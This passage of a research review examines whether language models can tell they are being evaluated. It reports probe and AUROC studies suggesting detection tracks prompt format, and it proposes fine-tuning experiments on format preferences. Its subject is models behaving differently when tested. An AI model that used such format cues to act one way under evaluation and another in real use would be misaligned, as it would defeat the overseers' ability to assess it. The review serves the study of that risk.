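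Other researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, usually to separate benchmark questions from casual conversations. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, objects that such a probe may learn only to recognise the benchmark format. To check, she rewrote ordinary user requests as benchmark questions and added conversational text from a dialogue test. The table shows how often each probe of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled the text a test.

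| Text | Usual probe | Probe trained on both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary requests | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output depended almost entirely on the prompt's format. Making ordinary requests more formal, without the rigid layout, barely changed it. The second probe did much better because its training data included tests and ordinary requests in both formats. But all the ordinary requests came from one collection of conversations, so this probe may have learned to recognise that collection rather than the difference between testing and use.

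*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same control to the models' own judgments. It measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The best of 37 open models scored 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, compared with 0.819 for people. When format and purpose were separated, the best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

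Instruction training raised detection scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised them by only about 0.07. This suggests later training is a source, although instruction-trained models may simply be better at answering the question.

The study also measured how models respond to harmful requests. Adding a statement that the situation was real lowered average compliance by 5.8 points, and adding one that a grader would assess the answer lowered it by 4.8. If the models complied less because they believed they were being tested, the two statements should have had opposite effects. Both may just make the request seem more serious.

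Even a probe's score for a model depends heavily on the researcher's wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a common method that averages the activations h for prompts with each framing and takes the difference:

d = mean(h | prompt announces a test) − mean(h | prompt suggests real use)

The score measures how well the direction d separates other tests from ordinary requests. Noël wrote six test framings and six non-test framings and tried all 36 combinations around identical tasks. Across four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the non-test framing moved the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. The tests and requests used for scoring also differ so much on the surface that a direction with no information about testing could reproduce a substantial part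 of published scores.

Models detect rigid formats, and when small models are asked to identify a test, their answers mention the format. There is little evidence that models treat a rigid format as a sign of a test during ordinary use. A direct experiment would send the same real request in conversational and rigid formats, without mentioning testing, and compare the model's behavior.

### Searching open data and training on invented formats

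Some developers, including the makers of the Olmo models, publish their pre-training data. Researchers can search it for tagged instructions, or check how often the text after a capitalised rule shows someone obeying it. Anthropic's course, as quoted by Willison, says that Claude usually favors the second of two options, possibly because second options were more often correct in its web training data. Researchers could test whether open web data has that pattern by counting how often the second option is correct in two-option questions with known answers. The count wouldn't show that the pattern caused Claude's preference, or that Anthropic's private data has it.

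Controlled fine-tuning could establish a cause. Researchers would invent a set of markers that never occurs in the pre-training data, then train two copies of an open base model on identical dialogues. Copy A would see the instructions inside the invented markers, and copy B would see them inside XML tags. Both would then answer new questions in both formats. The effect of training on the preference for the invented markers is

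effect = (A with new markers − A with tags) − (B with new markers − B with tags)

Suppose A scores 84% with the new markers and 80% with tags, while B scores 74% with the markers and 85% with tags. A's difference is 4 points and B's is −11, so the effect is 4 − (−11) = 15 points. Subtracting B's difference removes any general advantage of one format, such as clearer boundaries or, for tags, familiarity from pre-training. Repeating the training several times would show how much of the 15 points is noise.

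Researchers could test capitals with the same design, training one copy on dialogues in which capitalised rules take priority over others and another on dialogues in which the capitals are random. For schemas, they could reward one copy for valid JSON and another for valid XML, then see whether each loses accuracy in the other format. Testing the models after each training stage would separate the effects of instruction data from those of reinforcement learning.

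Such experiments would show how training can affect a model, but they couldn't show how a particular company trained its models. Anthropic and OpenAI could explain much of this by publishing the share of their instruction data that uses tags, Markdown or JSON, without releasing the data itself.
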